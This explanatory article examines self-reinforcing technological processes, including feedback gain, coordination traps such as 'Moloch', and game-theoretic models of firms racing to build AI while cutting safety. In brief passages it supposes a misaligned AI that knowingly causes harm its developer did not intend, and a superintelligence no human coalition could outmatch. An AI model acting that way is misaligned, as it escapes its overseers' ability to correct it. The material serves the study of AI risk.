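# Self-reinforcing technological processes as a source of catastrophic risk

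## Self-reinforcing processes and when they run away

A self-reinforcing process is one whose results cause more of the same process. Interest on savings earns further interest, and a rumour spreads faster as more people repeat it. Most such processes are harmless or useful, and most stop early. Researchers who study catastrophic risk, the risk of harm to humanity as a whole, worry about the few that might not stop in time. Many focus on processes around artificial intelligence (AI): rivalry among the companies and states that build it, the use of AI to speed up AI research, and the gradual handing over of human work and decisions to machines. They are concerned that such a process could end in disaster even if nobody intended it and every machine worked as its makers meant it to.

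### Feedback and loop gain

Feedback occurs when the output of a process becomes part of its input. In reinforcing feedback, which engineers call positive, a change causes more change in the same direction. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, and the microphone picks up the louder hum, until the loudspeaker howls. In correcting feedback, which engineers call negative, a change provokes a response that reduces it. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when a room cools and off when the room has warmed up again. "Positive" and "negative" don't mean good and bad here, since a bank run is positive feedback and sweating on a hot day is negative feedback.

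Whether a reinforcing loop fades or takes off depends on its loop gain, which is how much further change one unit of change produces after one trip round the loop. Suppose the gain is 0.8 and something outside the loop gives a push of 1. The first trip adds 0.8, the next adds 0.64, the one after that 0.512, and the additions shrink towards nothing. The total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

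At a gain of 0.8, the total levels off at five times the original push. At a gain of 1.1, each trip around the loop adds more than the one before. The tenth trip adds about 2.6 times the original push and the fiftieth about 117 times, and the total grows without limit until something outside the loop changes, such as a technician cutting the power. A loop with a gain just below 1 is stable in the strict sense but can still turn a small disturbance into a large one. A gain of 0.9 multiplies a push by 10, and a gain of 0.99 multiplies it by 100.

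Outside engineering, people seldom know the gain of the feedback loops that affect them, but financial markets are a partial exception. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) analyses a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of American shares from 1998 to 2010. It uses a model in which some price changes come from outside the market and earlier price changes trigger the rest, much as earthquakes trigger aftershocks. The loop gain in this model is the "branching ratio", n, the average number of further price changes that one price change directly triggers. When n is below 1, each price change from outside leads on average to n/(1 − n) further ones (four, at n = 0.8), and n equals the share of all price changes that the market generates itself. The paper estimates that outside information accounted for 70% of price changes in 1998 and less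 than 30% from 2007 on, which means the gain rose from about 0.3 to above 0.7.

The estimate is old and disputed. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) calls the two researchers' framework pioneering but mentions a debate about how best to estimate the ratio and how it has actually behaved. The ratio is also an average. Where chance plays a part, a gain above 1 makes an explosion possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the first few events may trigger nothing. For example, a traveller with an infectious disease may recover before meeting anyone.

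A loop's gain can also change over time. In an epidemic, each patient at first infects several others, but as more people become immune, each patient infects fewer, and the gain drops below 1. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*: "Positive feedback does not imply runaway growth." Shortages of material, energy or skill may limit a loop, as may diminishing returns. Showing that a reinforcing loop exists is therefore not enough to show that it is dangerous.

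### Why delay matters

Correcting feedback has to arrive in time. Suppose that a quantity doubles every four months and a legislature needs two years to pass a rule about it. The quantity will double six times before the rule passes, growing 64-fold (2⁶). It would grow only 8-fold if the legislature took one year, or if the legislature still took two years but the quantity doubled every eight months. The growth depends on the length of the delay relative to the doubling time, so people can limit it by shortening the delay or slowing the doubling.

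The systems analyst Donella Meadows included this comparison in a list of twelve places to intervene in a system. Counting from the most effective, the length of delays relative to the rate of change ranks ninth, the strength of correcting loops relative to what they have to correct ranks eighth, and the gain of reinforcing loops ranks seventh. She called the list a work in progress and warned against using it as a recipe. Many delays are hard to shorten, and *Leverage Points*, a university summary of her work, quotes her view that slowing the system down is usually more useful than wishing the delays were shorter. Late correction can also cause harm itself. For example, someone in a shower with slow pipes may turn up the hot tap, get scalded, and then turn it too far back.

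The 64-fold figure does not by itself mean that control has failed. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem for AI as a mismatch between the time separating important changes to the systems in use and the time people need to assess each change and respond to it. If the changes come faster than the responses, there is a lag. But existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, as a speed limit covers a faster car, and a developer can postpone a release until safeguards are ready. Delay is harmful when each round of growth requires a new decision, or when the growth itself removes options. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), an argument about AI regulation, stresses the loss of options. Once a company dominates a market or an infrastructure is in place, reversal becomes difficult or impossible, so the timing of a rule matters as much as its content. The effects of a rule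 also tend to come late and indirectly, which makes it hard for regulators to learn whether it worked.

### What counts as running away

A runaway process is a self-reinforcing process that outgrows people's means of correcting it. Sales of a new telephone may double every few months, but this growth is not a runaway process while the manufacturer can stop production on any day. A slow process can run away if people respond even more slowly. On an eroding hillside, thin soil feeds fewer plants, and fewer plants hold less soil. It may take decades before so much soil is lost that a farmer can no longer replant.

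Lock-in is a state that has become too expensive or too difficult to leave, such as a country's railway gauge. A runaway process may end in lock-in, but a locked-in state need not be growing. An accident differs from a runaway process because it has a point of failure, and repairing that point usually removes the danger. A spark from a faulty power line can start a forest fire, but repairing the line will not put out the fire once it is feeding itself.

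Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues use the term more loosely in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a study led from Google DeepMind. They describe a runaway process as marked by feedback loops that accelerate the process, and say such loops usually arise from interactions among many agents. Their leading example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. American share indices began to fall quickly at 2.32 pm, and by 2.47 a trillion dollars of market value had gone. Many experts blame automated trading programs, whose selling set off more selling. A circuit-breaker, which pauses trading, broke the cycle, and twenty minutes later the indices had recovered most of the loss. Filimonov and Sornette counted 194 price changes in one second at the peak, in a contract that had averaged about 1.5 a second in 2008.

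Gabriel and colleagues take their other examples from biology and computing. Peahens that prefer showy tails have sons with showy tails, so the preference and the tail spread together. This explanation goes back to the biologist Ronald Fisher in 1930. In "thrashing", programs competing for a computer's memory cause so much data swapping that they all slow down, which prolongs the competition.

By the stricter definition, the flash crash ran away from the human traders, who had no time to think, but not from the automatic pause. Whether a process has run away thus depends on who or what is supposed to correct it, so a claim that a process is "out of control" should name the controller. The example also shows why Gabriel and colleagues want researchers to find reinforcing loops early, learn which uses of AI damp or amplify them, and build in circuit-breakers for society at large. They also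 warn of tipping points, where a small worsening of conditions may push a group from cooperation into mutual defection. A larger improvement may then be needed to restore cooperation, so a circuit-breaker is more useful before such a point than after it.

Few AI assistants of the kind they discuss were in use when they wrote, so they base their case for expecting runaway processes among such assistants on analogy and on the complexity of the system. They do not think every such process is bad. If AI helps people find useful ideas and those ideas improve the next AI, the compounding could be welcome, provided someone keeps it within bounds.

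### A hard case: the bubble that bursts

A stock-market bubble is a hard case for the definition of a runaway process. Rising prices attract buyers, who push prices higher until too few new buyers are left and the price collapses. Since the bubble ends without anyone stopping it, it is unclear whether it ran away.

A process can run away even if it eventually stops. Nothing in the physical world grows forever, so if meeting any limit counted as control, no process would ever count as runaway. The more useful distinction is between a process that is corrected and one that exhausts what feeds it. A forest fire that stops only because it reaches the coast was not under control. Similarly, a bubble that regulators, lenders and sceptical investors could no longer restrain had run away, even though it later ran out of buyers. How far it grew depended on how much money it could draw in, not on how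 much loss the public could bear.

Other bubbles do not qualify. If investors who think a share is overpriced bet against it and bring the price down after a modest rise, correcting feedback has worked. A small craze does not qualify either if the authorities could easily have stopped it but saw no need. Cases are harder to classify when a central bank has the power to act but every official has a reason to wait. A control that nobody has reason to use must count as weak when judging risk, so "the means people have" in the definition must include their willingness to use them.

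### What closes the loop in society

In a society, feedback loops run through people's incentives, institutions and habits of mind. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, describes companies whose incentive to keep up with competitors leads them to shorten testing, which gives those competitors reason to hurry as well. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes an institutional cycle in which concentrated economic power produces weak rules, weak rules permit secrecy, and secrecy helps power to concentrate further. Filimonov and Sornette point to the psychological tendency to herd. Frightened investors copy one another's selling, and the falling price frightens more of them.

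These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured the gain in the first two examples. All three kinds of link can also form correcting loops. An investor earns money by betting against an overpriced share, a court awards damages that make the next company more careful, and public alarm after a disaster gives politicians a reason to act. The outcome depends on which loops are stronger and which act sooner.

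### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that public discussion of dangerous technology misses a good deal because it tends to look for a culprit or a defect. Misuse risk comes from people who use a technology unethically, for example to forge a video of a politician. Accident risk comes from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Structural risk comes from the situation the actors are in, and a risk is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave it roughly the same. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

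One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the railways ran exactly as planned. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like a plain accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when their new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the unit. The thought experiment seems to fail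 for this one death, since a single engineer who left the brake on might have prevented it. It holds for the level of risk across the industry, because other engineers under the same pressure would keep making similar choices.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) classify the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, slightly differently, as misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural risks. Misalignment, in their sense, means that an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Structural harms come from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. The paper sets structural risks aside because addressing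 them often requires new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. That is reasonable for an AI company, but it leaves open who will address those risks. Dafoe co-wrote both this paper and the study by Gabriel and colleagues, so the agreement among the three works on the importance of structure is not quite independent.

The categories overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge of their own. Most disasters mix bad intent, incompetence and bad incentives, and there is no agreed way to decide which was the main cause. Blame is a rough guide to which category applies. In a forum discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

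Runaway processes and structural risks overlap, but either can occur without the other. If better sensors and AI made it possible to find a rival's hidden nuclear submarines, both sides would have a new reason to strike early in a crisis. That danger is structural but doesn't require a self-reinforcing loop. A criminal who releases a self-copying computer worm, by contrast, is committing misuse, though the worm may then spread beyond anyone's control. Kilian, who treats harmful feedback loops as a separate category of structural risk, argues that they turn manageable problems into compounding ones. He cites unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, which all parties had considered unthinkable until its first use led the others to adopt it. Such cases show that these loops can occur, but not how common they are. Kilian also acknowledges that causes and effects in a loop are hard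 to separate.

The distinctions matter most when people choose a remedy. A government can respond to misuse by restricting access or punishing the offender, and a developer can retrain a hostile AI system or shut it down. None of these measures stops a process that many parties sustain, each with a reason to continue as long as the others do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that the parties must then change course together. Legislatures and courts can require this within a country. No equivalent authority can require it of countries, although states did agree on the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer and, during the Cold War, on a treaty to limit missile defences.

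## Coordination traps and the name Moloch

When many parties sustain a harmful process and each has a reason to continue as long as the others do, they are often in a coordination trap. Each party's best move leaves all of them worse off, and none can escape alone. Writers on AI risk also call this a multipolar trap, or "Moloch", as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named it in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, distinguishes two kinds of trap, which can end equally badly but have different remedies.

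### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two fish farms, A and B, share a lake. Each would earn 10 a month with clean water and no filter costs. A filter costs 4 a month, and each farm's unfiltered waste cuts both farms' profits by 3 a month. The table gives monthly profits, with A's first.

| | B filters | B doesn't filter |
|---|---|---|
| **A filters** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A doesn't filter** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

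A earns 1 more by not filtering, whatever B does: 7 instead of 6 if B filters, and 4 instead of 3 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so neither filters and both earn 4, although both would earn 6 if both filtered. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other. They would call filtering "cooperating" and not filtering "defecting".

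Suppose instead that the lake is so small that waste from one farm ruins it, at a cost of 6 to each farm, and waste from the second farm adds no further cost.

| | B filters | B doesn't filter |
|---|---|---|
| **A filters** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **A doesn't filter** | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B filters, A earns 6 by filtering too and 4 by not filtering. If B doesn't, A's filter is wasted money. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, and the farms may be stuck in the worse one only because neither trusts the other. A should filter if it thinks the probability that B will filter is above two-thirds, since 6 × 2/3 = 4.

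An outsider who saw two polluting farms earning 4 each could not tell which game they were playing, but the right remedy depends on the game. In the assurance game, each farm needs only good reason to believe that the other will filter. An agreed starting date and a look at the neighbour's filter may be enough, and nobody has to enforce the deal afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, B's promise doesn't help. A gains by cheating even if B keeps its word, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of 2 for not filtering would reduce the 7 to 5 and the 4 to 2, and each farm would then earn more by filtering, whatever its neighbour did.

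Repetition makes the two games more alike. Suppose the farms expect to go on sharing the lake, and each will stop filtering for good once the other has cheated. A farm that cheats then gains 1 this month and loses 2 in every later month, so mutual filtering is stable as long as each farm thinks the chance of another month is above one-third. Mutual pollution remains stable too, so the outcome again depends on trust. Repetition supports cooperation best among a few players who can watch one another. On a lake with a thousand farms, it may be impossible to tell who cheated, and a farm that switches off its own filter in protest hurts the honest farms as well as the cheater.

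### Alexander's argument

"Meditations on Moloch" takes its title from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Moloch was an ancient god to whom worshippers supposedly sacrificed children, and Ginsberg uses him as a symbol of what is inhuman in modern civilisation. Alexander describes fourteen traps, including sweatshops, arms races and cancer, and looks for a common pattern.

In his argument, many competitors want something that not all of them can have, such as customers, votes or food. They then get a chance to give up something else they value for an advantage. Those who take it prosper, and those who refuse die out, go bankrupt or copy the rest. Once everyone who remains has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead, but the value is gone. The same thing happens to the next value, and the process stops only when the competitors have nothing left to trade.

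One of Alexander's examples is an island of rats that have plenty to eat and spend their spare time on art. They multiply until food runs short. A group that gives up art to search for food loses slightly fewer of its young each generation, and eventually no artists are left. Selection produces this outcome without any rat having to be selfish or work out a strategy. He adds this role for selection to the prisoner's dilemma. A sweatshop owner and all his rivals may want to pay their workers more, but if any owner who raises wages goes bankrupt, wages stay low. The argument is weaker where selection is weaker, as it is while food is plentiful and the rats that make art survive.

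Alexander gives four reasons why life has not already sunk to bare subsistence. People currently have excess resources, so they can devote some to art and kindness without losing out to somebody more ruthless. Physical limits make some cruelty unprofitable, since starved slaves do less work. Companies have to please customers, and politicians have to please voters. A coffee plantation, for example, can't let its beans get too bad or its wages fall too low while buyers and workers can go elsewhere. Finally, people coordinate through laws, customs, guilds and friendships that punish those who defect.

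Alexander claims that advancing technology weakens all four. A robot that picks coffee more cheaply than a person removes the plantation owner's reason to care whether people will work there. A toxic pesticide can raise yields before customers or regulators know about it. Digital minds that could copy themselves would use up spare resources much faster than human families can. Alexander concedes that the internet helps people organise, but he expects other technologies to make some trade impossible to police, and he thinks no human coalition could outmatch a superintelligent AI.

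This step has the least evidence. Alexander describes how technology could weaken the restraints but does not measure whether it has done so on balance. Technology can also strengthen them. For example, a cheap chemical test can expose the pesticide, and satellites let states check one another's missile sites. His point about workers needs fewer assumptions than the rest, because it holds if machines become cheaper than people and people have no other source of income or power.

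### From a trap to a runaway process

A trap can stay the same size for decades, with the two fish farms still earning 4 a month. It becomes a runaway process when each sacrifice becomes the minimum for staying in the competition and the competitors always have something more to give up. Suppose a clothing manufacturer abolishes sick pay and lowers its prices. Its rivals have to do the same or lose their customers. Once they have all done so, going without sick pay no longer gives any firm an advantage, and restoring it would put a firm at a disadvantage. To get ahead again, a firm has to find another saving, perhaps by having fewer fire inspections.

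The cuts continue if the loop gain is above 1, as it is when each firm has to cut slightly more than its rival did to win customers back.

The dollar auction, another of Alexander's examples, shows this escalation in numbers. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Suppose the bids stand at 90 cents and $1. The lower bidder loses 90 cents by stopping, but only 10 cents if a bid of $1.10 wins. The other bidder then faces a loss of $1, which a winning bid of $1.20 would reduce to 20 cents. Each raise costs a bidder 20 cents more and might win a dollar, so the bidding can go far above the value of the prize and leave both bidders worse off than if they had stayed out.

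### The race for speed in financial trading

Financial markets offer a rare chance to measure such an escalation, because exchanges record the time of each order. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in the New York area, both of which follow the S&P 500 index. Their prices move together over minutes or hours, but over a thousandth of a second one price moves before the other. A computer that reacts quickly enough can buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one before the gap closes, which is a form of arbitrage.

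The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, halving about every 19 months. A summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, confirms that the profit from each gap stayed about the same. Competition only "raised the bar" for how fast a trader had to be, instead of eroding the profits as it normally would. According to the business school Chicago Booth, one company reportedly spent $300 million on an 825-mile cable route through the Allegheny Mountains, which cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Once its rivals matched that speed, the company lost its advantage and traders needed the same speed just to compete.

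Budish and his co-authors blame the design of the market. Exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When the price jumps in Chicago, the offers standing in New York are out of date for a moment, and the trader whose order reaches them first takes the profit. That profit depends on how far the price jumped, not on how fast the winner was, so faster computers don't shrink it. Traders who post standing offers protect themselves by quoting slightly worse prices, and ordinary investors bear the cost.

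As a remedy, Budish and colleagues propose holding an auction at short intervals, for example every tenth of a second, and processing all the orders from that interval together. A lead of 3 milliseconds then matters only if the news arrives just before an auction closes, which happens about 3% of the time. Even then, several fast traders may have seen the same news, and the auction favours whoever offers the best price. In slides from 2016, Budish summarised the effect as a shift from competition on speed to competition on price.

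The race is a prisoner's dilemma, since each trader profits from being faster whatever the others do. The proposal therefore changes the rules instead of relying on traders to trust one another. But it needs someone with the power to change them, and exchanges compete for fast traders' business and sell them fast connections. Alexander makes the more general point that institutions that could free others from a trap may be in one themselves. The measurements come from one pair of products and end in 2011, and the harm was wasted money, far short of a catastrophe. They are still good evidence that rivals can keep making a race more expensive to stay in while the prize stays the same.

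### Communities that govern a commons

People who share a pasture or a fishery can keep from ruining it without government control or division into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gathered field evidence of this, which many economists had not expected, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), and in 2009 she shared the Nobel prize in economics for her work on the subject. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money, which gave him a reason to look for them. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers who had fought over the best places began to draw lots each September, and each boat then moved one place along every day. A crew whose turn had come for a good place would defend it, so the system needed hardly any other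 policing.

Ostrom drew eight design principles from the arrangements that lasted:

- The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
- Rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
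- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government respects their right to organise.
- In large systems, small groups manage local matters within larger ones.

She also described fisheries and irrigation schemes that failed, and they lacked several of these features.

Alexander would accept much of this, since he counts customs and guilds among the institutions that keep people out of traps. But he thinks that in the long run only a single "Gardener" with power over everyone, in practice a superintelligent AI that shares human values, could protect those values from competition. Ostrom's evidence counts against this conclusion, since Törbel protected its pasture for centuries without such a ruler. Alexander admits that a single ruler brings a risk of tyranny. Rulers also face competition themselves, because even a king depends on generals who might replace him.

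Alexander's argument still applies where Ostrom's conditions do not hold. The villagers of Törbel could keep strangers off their pasture and count the cows. Companies in a world market often cannot keep newcomers out or see what their rivals are doing, and rival states have no common government. Ostrom and four colleagues acknowledged a similar difficulty in *Science* in 1999. They warned that global commons involve far more people, that faster change leaves less time to learn from experience, and that humanity has only one planet on which to make mistakes.

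### How rare perfect competition is

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that most of the misery Alexander's argument predicts has not arrived. He goes through the fourteen examples one by one. People often cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most countries spend a moderate share of their income on defence, employers often pay more than the minimum wage, and almost no cells are cancerous.

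His next essay, *Perfect Competition*, gives the reason. Competition destroys every other value only if it is perfect, which requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information and free entry and exit. The price then falls to the cost of production, and a firm that spends anything on kindness fails. Mowshowitz calls markets that come close to this "notably rare exceptions". Elsewhere, people and firms have slack, meaning spare money or time they can use for purposes other than winning. A system without slack also tends to collapse, because its members neglect maintenance and the next generation, which leaves it vulnerable to shocks. Something better may then replace it.

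Mowshowitz adds that people who expect ruthless competition often create it by acting ruthlessly in advance. The same happens in the assurance game, where a farmer who wrongly expects a neighbour to pollute will pollute. Gloomy predictions can therefore help sustain traps with this structure.

His optimism has limits. He describes "super-perfect" competition, in which firms lose money by staying but cannot easily leave. In ride-hailing, too many companies paid heavily to enter in the hope of large profits later. His reassurance also does not cover AGI and other very powerful optimisers, and he suspects that shocks might no longer break traps in a technologically advanced world that had stopped changing. His disagreement with Alexander is therefore mostly about the present. Both accept that many values survive today, but they put different weight on how long the protections will last, which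 present prosperity cannot settle.

Alexander later favoured a middle course between total competition and none. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he argued that a complex organ such as the eye needs such a balance to evolve. On that view, his original argument applies only to competition above some level of intensity, and it is hard to know where that level lies.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that assuming even 95% would make his outlook less bleak. The fish farms give a rough test of this. Suppose each farm gave its neighbour's profit 5% of the weight it gave its own. A farm that didn't filter would gain 1 and cost its neighbour 3, which it would count as only 0.15, so it would still pollute. If the same waste cost seven neighbours 3 each, the farm would count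 the harm as 1.05 and would filter. This much goodwill is therefore enough when the total harm to others is more than twenty times the gain. But the farm that filters still earns 1 less a month than it would by polluting, and it may not last in a market where only the most profitable survive.

### One name for many problems

Alexander named the system after a god because picturing it as a person makes it obvious that no person is in charge. The name has since spread into research, including *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), in which Batu El and James Zou study language models that compete for audiences. But using one name for all these problems can hide important differences. Cancer cells make no choices, so promises and fines are useless against them. Government subsidies to companies may survive because the recipients care about them more than individual taxpayers do, even if the recipients are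 not competing with one another.

Alexander's imaginary dictatorship without a dictator differs from most of his other cases because it is an assurance game. Every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. They all hate it, and each would gladly stop if he believed the others would. A credible public announcement might end the practice in a day, but it would not help the sweatshop owners.

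In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when to expect institutions to fail, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a finer classification with three kinds of failure. In the first, the people who decide gain little from deciding well. In the second, they lack information that others have but cannot convincingly pass on. In the third, a system is broken in several places at once, so no one can improve it by acting alone. Only the third is a coordination trap in the strict sense. For example, scientists submit papers to prestigious journals because universities reward it, and the journals stay prestigious because the best scientists submit to them. Changing this would require enough scientists and universities to switch together, whereas better incentives for the official in charge might cure the first kind of failure, and a trustworthy way to test experts' claims might cure the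 second.

Critics also complain that the name encourages people to find coordination failures everywhere. *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue whose title imitates Alexander's, blames almost all suffering on another Canaanite god, Mot, who brings death, famine and drought. A drought can cause starvation even among people who cooperate perfectly.

Despite these criticisms, Alexander's account of selection still holds for some cases, though fewer than his list suggests. Showing that an industry is one of them requires identifying what its firms give up, what advantage they gain by doing so, and what happens to a firm that refuses. It also requires finding out whether a firm would be better off refusing if its rivals refused too, because the firms may then need only a reason to trust one another.

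## Models of a race between speed and safety

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company would slow down if its rivals did. Some researchers study this question with formal models. They specify what each rival wants and can do, then work out how the rivals would act if each pursued its own interest. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, but the models help show which conditions make a race dangerous and how much a conclusion depends on assumptions that may be false.

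### Capability minus safety

Several later models respond to the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

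Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and a larger µ means that skill matters more compared with dropping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which often decides the race if µ is 2 but seldom does if µ is 20.

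The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, if five teams are bitter enemies (e = 1), µ = 2, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.4 in equilibrium. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.4 to the team, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.002. But it would have won one race in five anyway, and in those races it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The two effects cancel, so the team gains nothing by changing its level. At a safety level of 0.4, the probability of disaster is 60%.

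The same balance gives the general formula s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams instead of five, the formula gives complete safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team loses from reducing its safety only in races it would have won anyway, and it would win fewer races against more teams. The benefit of reducing safety, at any given level of safety, doesn't change with the number of teams.

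Knowledge about capabilities changes what the teams choose. The table compares three settings, again with e = 1, µ = 2 and safety capped at 1. In the formulas, x is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 67% |
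| Everybody's | Δ/e | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. With five teams, the strongest possible team (x = 2) chooses a safety level of 0.4, the same level that every team chose when none knew its own capability. Every weaker team chooses a lower level.

If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ, over the runner-up. The runner-up can draw level by choosing a safety level of s − Δ, which makes winning worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no incentive to catch up if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e. A narrower lead means less safety, and adding teams narrows the average lead. With µ = 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

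Armstrong and colleagues conclude that true information can be harmful, but in their model more competitors or more information can sometimes lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, with e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Public knowledge of capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams and e = µ = 0.5, the risk is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private. Complete ignorance is never riskier than either, and ignorant teams take no risks at all if µ is at least e times the number of teams.

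### Knowing where a rival stands

In that model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies races in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. The paper calls a race decisive if a small lead changes those odds a great deal. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting back on safety improves a team's chances more.

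When luck plays a part in a race, public knowledge can either reduce competition or intensify it. Rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but drop their precautions if they discover that they are close. Except in highly decisive races, the first effect is stronger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Ignorance can also intensify a race. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government pressed on partly because it did not know how much progress Germany had made.

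They also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. The more the losers' safety affects the overall risk, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be weak competitors who skimp on safety, and because each competitor can leave precautions to the others.

The effect of a gap between rivals depends on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks. The state that is behind waits until it has caught up if the two are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. In related work by the same researchers, a wider gap lowers the risk of disaster when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A plausible reason is that a state that expects its rival to win, and dreads that outcome, has little to lose by taking risks.

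Some experimental evidence supports the claim that falling behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous choice. An evolutionary model reproduced the pattern with a few simple strategies. Such models don't require anyone to work out an equilibrium, because strategies that earn more spread through a population and the others die out. A game among volunteers is weak evidence about governments or company boards, but it makes the claim less dependent on the assumption that competitors calculate perfectly.

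### More firms, more danger?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

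With enough firms, the risk becomes so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explained in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

A simple example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that a firm gains 10 if it wins safely and loses 10 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it, and that any winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability 0.6. Winning is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so the firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins, the firm's expected payoff is −0.6 × 10 = −6, so if somebody is going to win, the firm prefers to win itself. Making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't change that preference, because a catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins. *Strategic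 Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the timing of investment, uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible at an expected loss.

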